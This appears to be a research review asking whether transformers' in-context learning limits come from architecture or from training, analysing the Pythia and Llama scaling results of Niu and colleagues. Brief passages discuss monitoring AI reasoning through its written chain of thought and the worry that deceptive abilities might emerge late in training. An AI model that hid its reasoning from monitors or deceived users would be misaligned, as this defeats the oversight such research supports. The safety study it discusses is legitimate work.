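# Whether the limits of in-context generalisation come from the transformer architecture or from too little training

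## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

A language model can often do a task that nobody trained it for if its prompt (the text a user gives it) contains a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works less reliably when the prompt uses rare tokens, and even less reliably when gaps or distractions interrupt the pattern. These weaknesses may come from the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, or from the way developers have trained transformers so far. The cause affects how much researchers can infer about larger models from today's models.

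### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word or part of a word. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), "The Dursleys" makes four tokens, ending with "leys". A program called the tokenizer splits the text. It also sets the vocabulary, the complete list of tokens the model can read or write, which usually has tens of thousands of entries.

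The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for that token. In GPT-3, the model OpenAI published in 2020, the list has 12,288 entries. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and every layer adds something to each vector. One part of a layer works on each position in the text separately. The other part consists of attention heads, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as devices for moving information from one token to another. For a position *i*, a head divides its attention over that position and the earlier ones:

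attention(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

Here *q*ᵢ (the query) and *k*ⱼ (the key) are vectors that the head computes from the current contents of positions *i* and *j*. The better a key matches the query, the larger its position's share, and the shares sum to one. The head then takes a vector from each position and adds their sum, weighted by these shares, to position *i*.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. To produce a sentence, the model repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs again.

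The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine all these computations. Training sets them by having the model predict the next token over billions of tokens of text. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The weights stay fixed after training ends.

In-context learning is what a model can do from information in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->", a capable model continues with "Hund". *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses a translation task of this form. The German words must have appeared in the training data, so the prompt only indicates that the task is translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who presented GPT-3 and made the term popular in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, define it to cover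 both learning a new task on the spot and recognising one already learned. Olsson and colleagues use the term more broadly still, for the way a model's predictions improve as a text goes on, and measure it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th.

In-context generalisation is in-context learning that still works on tokens, tasks or lengths unlike those common in training. How models learn in context is only partly understood, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call the mechanisms "still largely unknown" in *Learning without training*.

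### The rule and the objection

The best-understood piece of the mechanism is the induction head. After a text of the form A B … A, such a head makes B more likely as the next token. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" at the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues define the heads by this behaviour, and they test for it on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence, and if its output raises that token's logit. (It takes two heads in successive layers to build one, and the models with a single layer never formed any.)

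Random tokens make a good test because a model cannot have memorised their order. Elhage and colleagues had already shown induction heads in a two-layer model attending to the right places in a random sequence repeated three times. Olsson and colleagues concluded from observations of this kind that the heads carry out a simple algorithm rather than using a stored table of which tokens tend to follow which. They wrote that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", provided the early part of the text is a fair guide to the later part.

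Niu and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of different sizes with saved copies from throughout training. They hold that in-context learning (ICL) performance depends on token statistics (how common the tokens are in training text) and on task configuration (settings such as gap length or the number of distractors). They argue that these dependencies appear "fundamental to ICL, rather than mere byproducts of training constraints", and that further scaling will probably not remove them.

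The two claims conflict less than their wording suggests. Olsson and colleagues described a rule that certain heads follow, while Niu and colleagues measured whether the whole model ranks the right token first. An induction head could satisfy the definition by raising the logit of B for every possible A and B, yet raise it more for common tokens than for rare ones. Other parts of the network also affect the logits, so another token can rank first when the head raises B only slightly. A drop in accuracy on rare tokens therefore refutes the idea that models copy all patterns equally well, but it does not show that the heads lack a general rule, or by itself show what causes the drop.

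### Where a limit can come from

Architecture and too little training are only two of at least six reasons a model can fail an in-context task, and the remedies differ.

- The architecture cannot express the task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can complete A B … A patterns only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas a small two-layer transformer suffices.
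- Suitable weights exist, but training does not find them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and got under 1% accuracy with the standard method and 100% with a different one.
- The training data or the tokenizer steers the model elsewhere. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that small transformers judged new items by their resemblance to the examples in the prompt, until the researchers trained them on sequences that demanded a rule.
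- Training stopped too soon. The largest Pythia model could copy almost nothing from its prompt at training step 512, and by step 1,000 the ability had begun to appear.
- The model gets too little computation at answer time. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) contains a proof that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve a certain chain-following task in one step, though a single-layer one can if it writes out intermediate steps.
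- The prompt contains too little information. Brown and colleagues give the example of asking someone for "a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves the format and contents open.

Only a failure of expression is an architectural limit beyond argument, and only stopping too soon is a problem that plain extra training is sure to fix. The rest are easy to misfile. Multiplication is a good case, because a researcher who tried only larger models could have put the blame on the architecture. When Bai and colleagues went from two layers and four heads to twelve layers and eight heads, accuracy stayed below 1%. (Size was not wholly irrelevant: they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% and stalled there.)

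Whether the model learned multiplication depended on how it was trained. Each middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from earlier columns. With the standard method, the model learned the first two digits and the last one, then the third, and got no further. One successful method started with worked steps in the training examples and removed them a few at a time. Another used no worked steps but added a training signal that made the model predict the running sum for each column.

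*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) warns against another confusion, between the architecture and the inference method, which is the way the model runs when it answers. A forward pass through a given transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of computations in sequence, however many it does in parallel. A model that writes out its reasoning, a practice known as chain of thought, gets another pass for every token it writes. The proof about the chain-following task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* covers answers given in one step or in any constant number of steps, and it assumes limited numerical precision and some standard but unproven conjectures of complexity theory. When a model fails a test that requires an immediate answer, that requirement may be the reason, and the same weights might pass if the model were allowed more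 steps.

An ambiguous prompt can also make a model appear to generalise poorly. Chan and colleagues used items with two features each. The prompt shows AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then asks about BX. A model that has learned the rule that the first feature decides the label gives BX the label of BW. BX resembles AX and BW equally, so a model that goes by overall resemblance splits its answers between the two labels. Nothing in the prompt makes either answer wrong, but a test that accepts only the rule would give the second model a lower score. Among their language models, one with a billion parameters went almost purely by resemblance, and one with 70 billion leaned noticeably toward the rule. In their small transformers, adding layers and heads changed nothing, while new training data changed the result completely. The same tendency can therefore look fixed or changeable,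 depending on the experiment.

### Expressible, learnable, learned

A task is expressible if the architecture can perform it with some setting of its weights, learnable if training can find such a setting, and learned if this particular model's training did find one. Every learned task is learnable and every learnable task is expressible, but an expressible task may not be learnable, and a learnable task may not have been learned.

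"Learnable" means little until someone specifies the training procedure, the data and the budget. Bai and colleagues' small transformer learned four-digit multiplication under one procedure but, as far as they could tell, could not learn it under another. Transformers can also fail to learn much simpler tasks that they can express. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) invented a language in which every sequence is a single token repeated. They proved that, for a vocabulary of any size, weights exist that predict it almost perfectly. They then trained transformers with 106 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on it, using vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. Training went worse as the vocabulary grew, and at the top of the range no learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) they tried gave proper convergence. The resulting models repeated a token for a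 few steps and then produced other tokens, even though each token had appeared about 300 times on average in the training text.

Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the output layer, which must turn a vector of 576 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the correction signal has to pass back through the same layer, which compresses it into a vector of the same small size. They calculate that 95 to 99% of the signal's magnitude is lost in this step in five families of real language models, including Pythia. Each of their runs used 41 million tokens, so longer training might still have succeeded. The experiment does show that ordinary training may not produce an ability even when a proof shows that the architecture can express it.

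What a transformer can express sometimes matches what it learns in training. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which formal languages (sets of strings defined by a precise rule) a transformer with limited numerical precision can recognise. In its experiments, trained transformers generalised perfectly to new lengths on languages inside that class and consistently failed on languages outside it. There is no general theory of when to expect such a match. Which formal languages gradient descent can teach a transformer "remains wide open", according to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), which proves a convergence guarantee for just one.

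An architectural limit is a failure that would persist with any weights the architecture allows, or with any that training can reach. A training constraint is a failure that more, different or better-arranged training of the same architecture would remove. Niu and colleagues' conclusion about scaling rules out, at most, more training as a remedy. It leaves open different data and better-arranged training, and better-arranged training removed the failure on multiplication.

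### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Both sides are concerned with safety. Olsson and colleagues worried that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour hard to anticipate after a long prompt, since the model can in effect acquire abilities after training. Niu and colleagues reply that in-context learning has limits that people assessing AI security should take into account, and conjecture a theoretical ceiling on what a model can gain from context alone.

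That reassurance lasts only as long as the limit does. If poor copying of rare tokens comes from the architecture, an assessor can expect it in later models of the same design. If it comes from training, a developer might remove it by changing the data mix or the tokenizer, perhaps unintentionally. A forecast that relied on the limit would then fail, and the scaling curve would not have shown this in advance.

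Safety researchers already rely on another limit of this kind. A transformer can do a lot of computation in parallel but little in series unless it writes its steps down (*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026), so hard reasoning should leave a written trace that people can monitor. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests that assumption in practice. Across 43 benchmarks, it estimates how long a person would typically need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time when it isn't allowed to write anything down. A proof about fixed depth cannot give that number, because it does not show how much a model with many layers can do before it reaches the limit.

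## The scaling study behind the claim

The forecast that further scaling will probably not remove these weaknesses comes from one study, which Niu and colleagues published in October 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They found that models can follow patterns they cannot have memorised, but that this ability is "still built on token statistics", as they put it in an online summary. They therefore rejected two rival accounts of in-context learning. In one, it is an illusion, because a model memorises so much text during training that it has already met something close to any prompt. In the other, training builds a symbolic algorithm into the model, a rule that treats all tokens alike.

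### The models and the prompts

Niu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, using ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every size the same way, on the same text in the same order, so the models differ mostly in size. It also saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.) Researchers can therefore check whether a weakness shrinks as models grow and whether it shrinks with more training.

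Niu and colleagues built their main prompts from random tokens, as earlier tests of induction heads had done, for two reasons. Ordinary benchmark questions may have leaked into the training text, so a model could answer them from memory. Even a list of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ different strings of ten, so a given random string will almost certainly not have occurred in that text. It is also nearly impossible to change how rare the words in a natural sentence are without changing anything else about it.

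The simplest task is literal sequence copying, in which a random sequence appears, breaks off, and starts again. An invented example:

> river candle seven market grey ladder onion river candle seven market

A model that follows the pattern continues with "grey". The length of the pattern and the distance between its two occurrences define each version of the task. The gapped version also inserts random tokens within the pattern.

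In the word content task, the prompt pairs groups of words with labels, and the model has to work out which words decide the label. Another invented example:

> lamp copper: A; fish violin: B; bread lamp:

Here "lamp" goes with A and "fish" with B, so the answer is A. The other words are distractors. The settings are the numbers of clue words, labels and distractors.

Besides a word index task, which asks for the word at a given position in a list, the study included translation and counterfactual tasks. The counterfactual prompts contradict something the model has learned, and the right answer follows the prompt. Both tasks also depend on knowledge from training, so they are a less clean test of what a model can take from its prompt.

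The tokens were whole words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English text, unless a test called for something else. Each setting had 1,000 prompts, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right token the highest probability in its vocabulary. At that sample size, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about four points between two scores in that range may be due to chance.

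### Copying, gaps and distractors

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten Pythia sizes. In the copying rows, the pattern is 10 tokens long and its occurrences are 10 tokens apart. The word content rows have two clue words and two labels.

| Task and setting | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 51.8 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
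| Copying, gap of 5 | 17.9 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 86.5 | 74.1 | 84.4 |
| Copying, gap of 10 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 76.1 | 58.9 | 70.7 |
| Word content, no distractors | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Word content, 5 distractors | 40.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 37.1 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

Plain copying appears quite suddenly as models get bigger. The three smallest Pythia models (14, 31 and 70 million parameters) stayed below 8% accuracy in every copying setting. On plain copying, the 160-million model got about half of the prompts right and the 410-million model got nearly all of them. Niu and colleagues take this as proof that in-context learning is more than memorisation. The inference is sound, since the prompts were new to the models.

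The near-perfect scores depend on giving the model enough to match. When the pattern and the distance were each a single token, accuracy was 38.1% at 410 million parameters and 62.0% at 12 billion. At two tokens each, it was 81.6% and 93.3%. So even on this task, larger models improved where there was room to.

A gap of 10 random tokens cut the largest model's score from 99.9% to 70.7%. Larger models generally did better here too, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model beat both of the larger ones. It led the 6.9-billion model by 17 points, far too much to be chance. The Llama models handled gaps much better than Pythia did. Niu and colleagues found that longer gaps and shorter patterns both make the task harder, but the gap matters far more in the settings they tabulate. With a gap of 10, the largest model scored between 64% and 71% whether the pattern was 5, 10 or 20 tokens long.

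Sensitivity to distractors is the clearest example of a weakness that larger models did not fix. With ten distractors in the word content task, a model with 410 million parameters scored 65.7%, and one about 29 times as large scored 66.9%. Both did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. More labels also lowered accuracy. With one clue word and five distractors, the largest model fell from 68.9% with two labels to 42.3% with five, although the score expected from guessing also falls, from 50% to 20%.

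Niu and colleagues list extra features, meaning more words to identify, among the things that make the task harder. But with two labels and five distractors, the largest model scored higher with more clue words: 68.9% with one, 82.3% with two, 88.0% with three and 92.6% with five. One would expect this if each extra clue word gives the model another chance to spot the right label.

### Common and rare tokens

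The second weakness concerns which tokens the pattern contains. Testing it directly requires knowing how often each token occurs in the training text. Counting tokens in a web-sized collection takes an enormous amount of computing, and the developers of many models, including GPT and Llama, do not publish their training text. Niu and colleagues used the tokenizer index, the number that identifies each token in the vocabulary, instead of these counts.

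A token's index is related to how common the token is because most tokenizers are built with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token, which gets the next free index. More common tokens therefore tend to have lower indices. The match is imperfect because developers often build a tokenizer on different text from the text they train the model on.

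The test itself was plain copying with a pattern length and a distance of 10. In place of words from the Brown corpus, the tokens came from one band of 1,000 index numbers at a time, such as 10,000 to 11,000 or 30,000 to 31,000. This gave 51 accuracy scores for each model, one per band. The next step was to calculate the Pearson correlation between a band's position and the model's accuracy on it:

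*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*ᵢ is the index of band *i*, *y*ᵢ is the accuracy on that band, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all bands. An *r* of −1 means accuracy falls along a perfectly straight line as the index rises, and an *r* of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

The correlation was −0.70 for the models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and −0.76 for the one with 12 billion. With 51 bands, correlations this strong would come up by chance less than once in ten million times if accuracy and index were unrelated. A straight line accounts for roughly 50 to 60% of the variation between bands (the square of the correlation). Something else, or a relationship that isn't straight, accounts for the rest.

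A correlation measures how regularly accuracy falls, not how far. An *r* of −0.7 could come from a drop of two points between the most common band and the rarest, or from a drop of forty. Niu and colleagues plot the drop but don't state it as a number. They do report that the models of 410 million parameters and up copied whole words from the Brown corpus correctly 98.6 to 99.9% of the time. That is better than on any of the index bands, even the one with the lowest numbers, which suggests that frequency is not the only property of a token that matters.

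The same pattern appeared outside Pythia. Llama's tokenizer has about 100,000 regular tokens, followed by 28,000 rare ones for languages other than English. Over the regular tokens, the correlation was −0.89 for the one-billion-parameter model, −0.74 at three billion and −0.63 at eight billion. It was −0.94 for the eight-billion version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy dropped sharply at exactly the point where the rare tokens begin. A quirk of Pythia's training is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, and Niu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the trend is inherent to in-context learning.

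Olsson and colleagues' rule for induction heads was supposed to hold for any A and B, and they had already observed that the heads can match a token to a similar earlier one and continue with something similar to what followed it. Niu and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain their own result. A head that matches similar tokens can still follow a fixed procedure, and nothing in that procedure makes it work worse when the tokens are rare.

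### Common tokens first

A weakness in a finished model might simply mean that training ended too early. To check this, Niu and colleagues repeated the copying test on checkpoints saved during training, leaving out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters. They describe those models as showing no competence at copying, although the 160-million model had copied correctly on about half of the prompts.

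The 12-billion-parameter model succeeded on common tokens first. At steps 64 and 512, it got between 0.1% and 0.8% of prompts right in the most common bands and none in the others. That is only one to eight prompts in a thousand, so these early scores are weak evidence. By step 1,000, it had real success on common tokens but still failed on many rarer ones. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the rarer bands caught up considerably, though not completely.

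Accuracy can exaggerate how abruptly an ability appears, because it stays the same when the right token rises from ten-thousandth place to second, then increases when the token reaches first. Niu and colleagues therefore also measured log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right token, which reflects each improvement as it happens. Common tokens were still ahead of rare ones, and the jump between steps 512 and 1,000 still appeared, after a period of decline. Olsson and colleagues had seen a similar sudden change in their own models when induction heads formed, and Niu and colleagues conjecture that this is the same event. Pythia has no checkpoints between those two steps, so nobody can examine the transition more closely with this suite.

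To follow the difference between common and rare tokens through the rest of training, they used two measures of the gap:

- accuracy on the first band minus accuracy on the last, which begins at index 50,000
- accuracy on the best band minus accuracy on the worst

Both gaps were widest around step 1,000, when copying first worked at all. They then narrowed and levelled off above zero in every model, at roughly the same height whatever the model's size. (The second measure cannot fall below zero, and chance variation alone would keep it above zero, so only the first could have shown the gap closing completely.)

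The correlation across all 51 bands followed a similar course. Its strength was about 0.95 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 (14% of the way through training) and stayed there until the end. Further training on new text did little to change how regularly accuracy fell as the index rose.

### Settings that move together

The harder task configurations, with gaps and distractors, had too few settings to correlate the way the 51 bands were, so the study compared each setting's accuracy curve over training. Accuracy on word content and on gapped copying peaked and dipped at the same training steps. Easier settings improved faster at first, and then the differences between settings stayed about the same.

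To check the impression, Niu and colleagues used Johansen's test for cointegration, a method from econometrics. Let *x* be the accuracy with one distractor and *y* the accuracy with ten, both measured at every checkpoint. Each curve may wander, but the two are cointegrated if, for some fixed number *b*, *y* − *b*·*x* keeps returning to a constant level. Prices of the same good in two neighbouring towns often behave this way, drifting over the years while trade limits the difference between them.

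Correlation would not be enough here because any two rising curves correlate, even if they are unrelated, and accuracy on almost every task rises during training. Cointegration is stricter because it requires a stable relationship that holds through the curves' ups and downs. The test confirmed that the curves for different settings have such a relationship.

Niu and colleagues conclude from this that more training is unlikely to remove the dependence on task configuration. If hard settings were slowly catching up with easy ones, the relationship between their curves should have changed during training. The test covers the curves only up to step 143,000, so any claim about later steps assumes that the relationship continues.

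### Translation and counterfactuals

Not everything levelled off early. For the translation task, Niu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 500 simple English nouns with their equivalents in German, French, Spanish or Italian. They then cut the list by hand to 200, preferring single-token words.

Translation improved gradually and was still improving late in training, whereas copying jumped between steps 512 and 1,000. Translation performance at each model's best checkpoint also rose steadily with model size. So one kind of in-context task benefited from both more training and larger models throughout the range Pythia covers. Part of that gain may come from memorising more vocabulary.

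Niu and colleagues describe the rise with size as a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the number of parameters, *N*. In the preprint, the formula makes performance proportional to −2.77 × 10⁻⁷ × *N*^0.6675. The minus sign cannot be right, because it implies that larger models do worse. Without it, the formula gives about 1.5 at 12 billion parameters, but accuracy cannot exceed 1. A constant term may be missing. The steady rise in the plotted scores does not depend on the formula, but the printed version is not a reliable way to predict the score of a larger model.

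Accuracy on the counterfactual task was less predictable, rising and dipping so much during training that Niu and colleagues plotted a running average over five checkpoints. They expected these fluctuations, since the task is arguably the hardest of the six. The model must have learned a fact, detect that the prompt overrides it, and then produce an answer that its training made improbable.

Some researchers worry that harmful abilities, such as deceiving users, could emerge late in training without warning. Niu and colleagues reply, based on the gradual growth on translation, that in-context learning is detectable from about step 1,000 and then develops along a measurable path. Their results support this for translation, but copying appeared abruptly, at least at the spacing of the available checkpoints, and the counterfactual scores were hard to predict from one checkpoint to the next.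 They did not test deception or any other harmful ability.

### Inside the largest model

Niu and colleagues also looked for a trace of these stages inside the 12-billion-parameter model. Its last step uses the unembedding matrix *W* to convert a vector of 5,120 numbers into a logit for every token. Singular value decomposition, *W* = *USV*ᵀ, separates this matrix into 5,120 independent directions. Each direction is one way the model's internal state can affect its choice of token.

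For each checkpoint, they ran 1,000 prompts from each of the six tasks and measured how strongly each direction, taken alone, favoured the right answer. They recorded the highest logit that any single direction reached and the number of directions that passed a threshold of 0.2.

Accuracy developed very differently across the six tasks, but these two figures each followed the same course on all of them. The best single direction peaked very early, around step 1,000, when the gap between common and rare tokens was also widest, and then slowly weakened. The number of useful directions peaked around step 20,000, when the correlation settled, and then declined to a level above zero.

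Niu and colleagues hypothesise that a few dominant directions may handle the common, simple cases that the model learns first, and that spreading the work over more directions may go with the ability to handle rarer ones. Their evidence is that the two changes have similar timing. They did not remove or alter any of the directions to see whether this affected the copying of rare tokens, so the analysis does not identify a mechanism that would keep the gap open.

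### How the curves become a forecast

The difference between common and rare tokens settled at about the same size in every Pythia model with 410 million parameters or more, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the models' small size does not cause it. The difference also stopped shrinking long before training ended, so they conclude that too little training does not cause it either. They treat gaps and distractors in the same way, citing the cointegrated curves as evidence that more training would not remove the differences.

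They state this more firmly in some passages than in others. At one point they write that the differences "cannot be bridged by simply scaling up the model". When they discuss the two weaknesses together, they say more cautiously that the kind of generalisation Olsson and colleagues described is "not likely achievable" through more training or more parameters, and that its limits "appear to be" fundamental. In the conclusion, they call the mixture of generalisation and dependence on token statistics "likely an inherent feature" of in-context learning and of language models.

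The softer versions of the claim fit the evidence better. The evidence consists entirely of measurements on finished models and their checkpoints, which can make a trend look settled but cannot show that no larger or longer-trained model would break it. Claiming that models "cannot" do something includes models that nobody had trained, so it would need an argument about why the gap exists.

In their softer forecast, Niu and colleagues expect only that scaling will not produce copying that works equally well for every token and in every configuration. A larger model could fall short of that standard and still copy rare tokens far more accurately than Pythia does.

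## What the scaling curves can and cannot support

The forecast that scaling will not close the gap depends on larger or longer-trained models behaving like the Pythia models, and on the curves having flattened because of something in in-context learning itself. The study already reports numbers relevant to the first assumption.

### The Llama scores

Niu and colleagues ran the same tasks on four Llama models from Meta. The table compares some of those scores, in per cent, with Pythia's. In the copying rows, the pattern is 20 tokens long and its occurrences are 20 tokens apart. The word content rows have four labels and ten distractors, so guessing among the labels would score 25%. The last column shows the 8B model after Meta tuned it to follow instructions.

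| Task and setting | Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no gap | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Copying, gap of 10 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| Word content, 5 clue words | 64.8 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 90.4 | 94.6 |
| Word content, 1 clue word | 39.9 | 38.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
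| Word index, 11th word of 20 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

With a gap of ten tokens, Llama 3.2 1B copied correctly 92.7% of the time, while Pythia 12B, which has about ten times as many parameters, did so 64.8% of the time. The standard error of that difference is under two percentage points. So a gap of this length does not reduce accuracy by a third in every transformer of Pythia's size.

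The results for word content with five clue words are less regular. Llama 3.2 1B did much worse than both Pythia 12B and the Pythia model of its own size. Llama 3.2 3B was barely above guessing, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4%. Extrapolating from the two smaller Llama models would have predicted failure for the 8B model. Pythia's scores are also erratic, at 70.0% with 1.4 billion parameters, 43.3% with 2.8 billion and 61.3% with 12 billion.

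The table cannot show what caused these differences, because the two families differ in at least five ways:

- **Amount of text.** Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, give about 300 billion training tokens for every size. Meta gives more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 9 trillion for the two smaller models, which is about 50 and 30 times as much.
- **Kind of text.** Pythia learned from the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets. Meta has not released Llama's training text.
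- **Tokenizer.** Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries and Pythia's about 50,000, so the same words can become different tokens.
- **Distillation.** Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down the 8B model and then training them partly to imitate larger Llama models. Their scores are a poor guide to what a model of that size would learn from raw text alone.
- **Layer design.** In Pythia, the two parts of a layer work side by side on the same input. In Llama, the second part works on the output of the first.

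The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B was trained on up to 30 times as much as Pythia 1B and still scored 26 points lower on word content.

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of the 8B model, which have the same architecture and size. Accuracy fell from 90.8% before instruction tuning to 53.9% after it when the pattern was 5 tokens long, its occurrences were 10 apart and the gap was 10. This difference comes from training, so architecture and size alone do not determine how severe the weakness is. But because the tuning made the weakness worse, the result does not show that training can remove it.

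Niu and colleagues can fairly reply that they forecast some remaining dependence on task configuration, and Llama 3.2 1B does still lose seven points from gaps. The last two rows support them more clearly. With one clue word and ten distractors, no model got above 44%, and none could reliably pick out the eleventh word in a list of twenty. Training on 50 times as much text helped very little in those settings. But an assessor who had relied on Pythia's 35-point loss from gaps would have been badly wrong about a Llama model a tenth of the size.

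### How far a plateau reaches

The Pythia curves look settled from about step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, a period in which the total training text grew about sevenfold. Llama 3.1 8B's training run used 50 times as much text as a whole Pythia run, so a forecast about scaling has to extrapolate well beyond Pythia's range.

A slow decline is easy to miss over a sevenfold range. Suppose that the gap *g* between common and rare tokens shrinks as a small power of the amount of training text *T*, starting from *g*₀ when the amount is *T*₀:

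*g*(*T*) = *g*₀ · (*T*/*T*₀)^−0.1

As an illustration, assume the gap is proportional to *T*^−0.1, where *T* is the amount of training text. Nobody has measured this exponent. Between steps 20,000 and 143,000, *T* grows by a factor of 7.15, and 7.15^−0.1 is 0.82, so the gap falls by 18%. Training on 50 times more text would multiply it by a further 50^−0.1, or 0.68. A gap of 10 points at step 20,000 would therefore be 8.2 points when Pythia's training ended and 5.6 points after as much text as Llama 3.1 8B had.

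The expected fall in the gap from 10 points to 8.2 is about as large as the sampling error. If accuracy is 95% on common tokens and 85% on rare ones, with 1,000 prompts each, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. The standard error of the change in the gap from one checkpoint to another is then 1.9 points, so comparing two checkpoints could not distinguish this decline from no decline. The other measure, best band minus worst, is even less sensitive, because chance alone would put about three points between them even if all 51 bands had a true accuracy of 95%.

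Niu and colleagues had many more than two checkpoints, though, since Pythia has 124 from step 20,000 on. Averaging the gap over the first twenty and the last twenty would cut the standard error of the change to about 0.4 points if the errors were independent, and a decline of the size in the example would then be about three standard errors. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are probably not independent, because a model's accuracy drifts up and down during training. Still, a fitted slope with a confidence interval would have shown how fast the gap could still be shrinking. The study instead describes the plotted curves and says "the gap stabilised".

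The evidence on model size covers a wider range, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, a factor of 29. If the gap shrank as size to the power −0.1, it would fall by 29% over that range. That drop would be easier to notice, but the gaps were about the same at every size.

Other behaviour in the same family of models changed long after step 20,000. Biderman and colleagues gave the models multiplication and addition questions, with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, and counted how often each number in the questions had appeared in the text each checkpoint had trained on. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on these counts only after step 65,000 (45% of the way through training), so an experiment stopped at step 60,000 would have missed the effect. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth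 kept widening.

This result supports both sides. It suggests that a flat stretch of a Pythia curve is weak evidence about later training steps, but the later change made the models depend more on frequency. Arithmetic also draws on what a model remembers from training, so performance on copying random tokens may not change in the same way.

Forecasts from small or early models have also failed on memorisation. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia models 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised only 55% of the passages that the 12-billion model did. At about step 22,500, the 12-billion model had memorised only half of the early passages that it could reproduce at the end of training. Predicting single passages is harder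 than predicting an average, so the risk is probably smaller for a forecast of average accuracy.

### Correlation and the size of the gap

The correlation between token index and accuracy held steady from step 20,000 on, which is part of the case for a plateau. But a correlation can stay steady while the gap closes quickly.

Suppose a model copies 95% of prompts correctly in the most common band and 75% in the rarest, with the other bands in between. If further training removes four out of every five errors in every band, accuracy rises to 99% in the most common band and 95% in the rarest, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. The Pearson correlation between frequency and accuracy stays the same, because each accuracy *y* has become 80 + 0.2*y*, and adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change a Pearson correlation.

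A correlation can be strong even when the gap is small. A straight-line fall from 99% to 95% across the 51 bands, with no variation apart from sampling error, would give a correlation of about −0.9.

Niu and colleagues tracked the gap in points as well as the correlation, and both levelled off. The levelling off of the gap is the evidence that matters for their forecast, and the steady correlation adds little to it.

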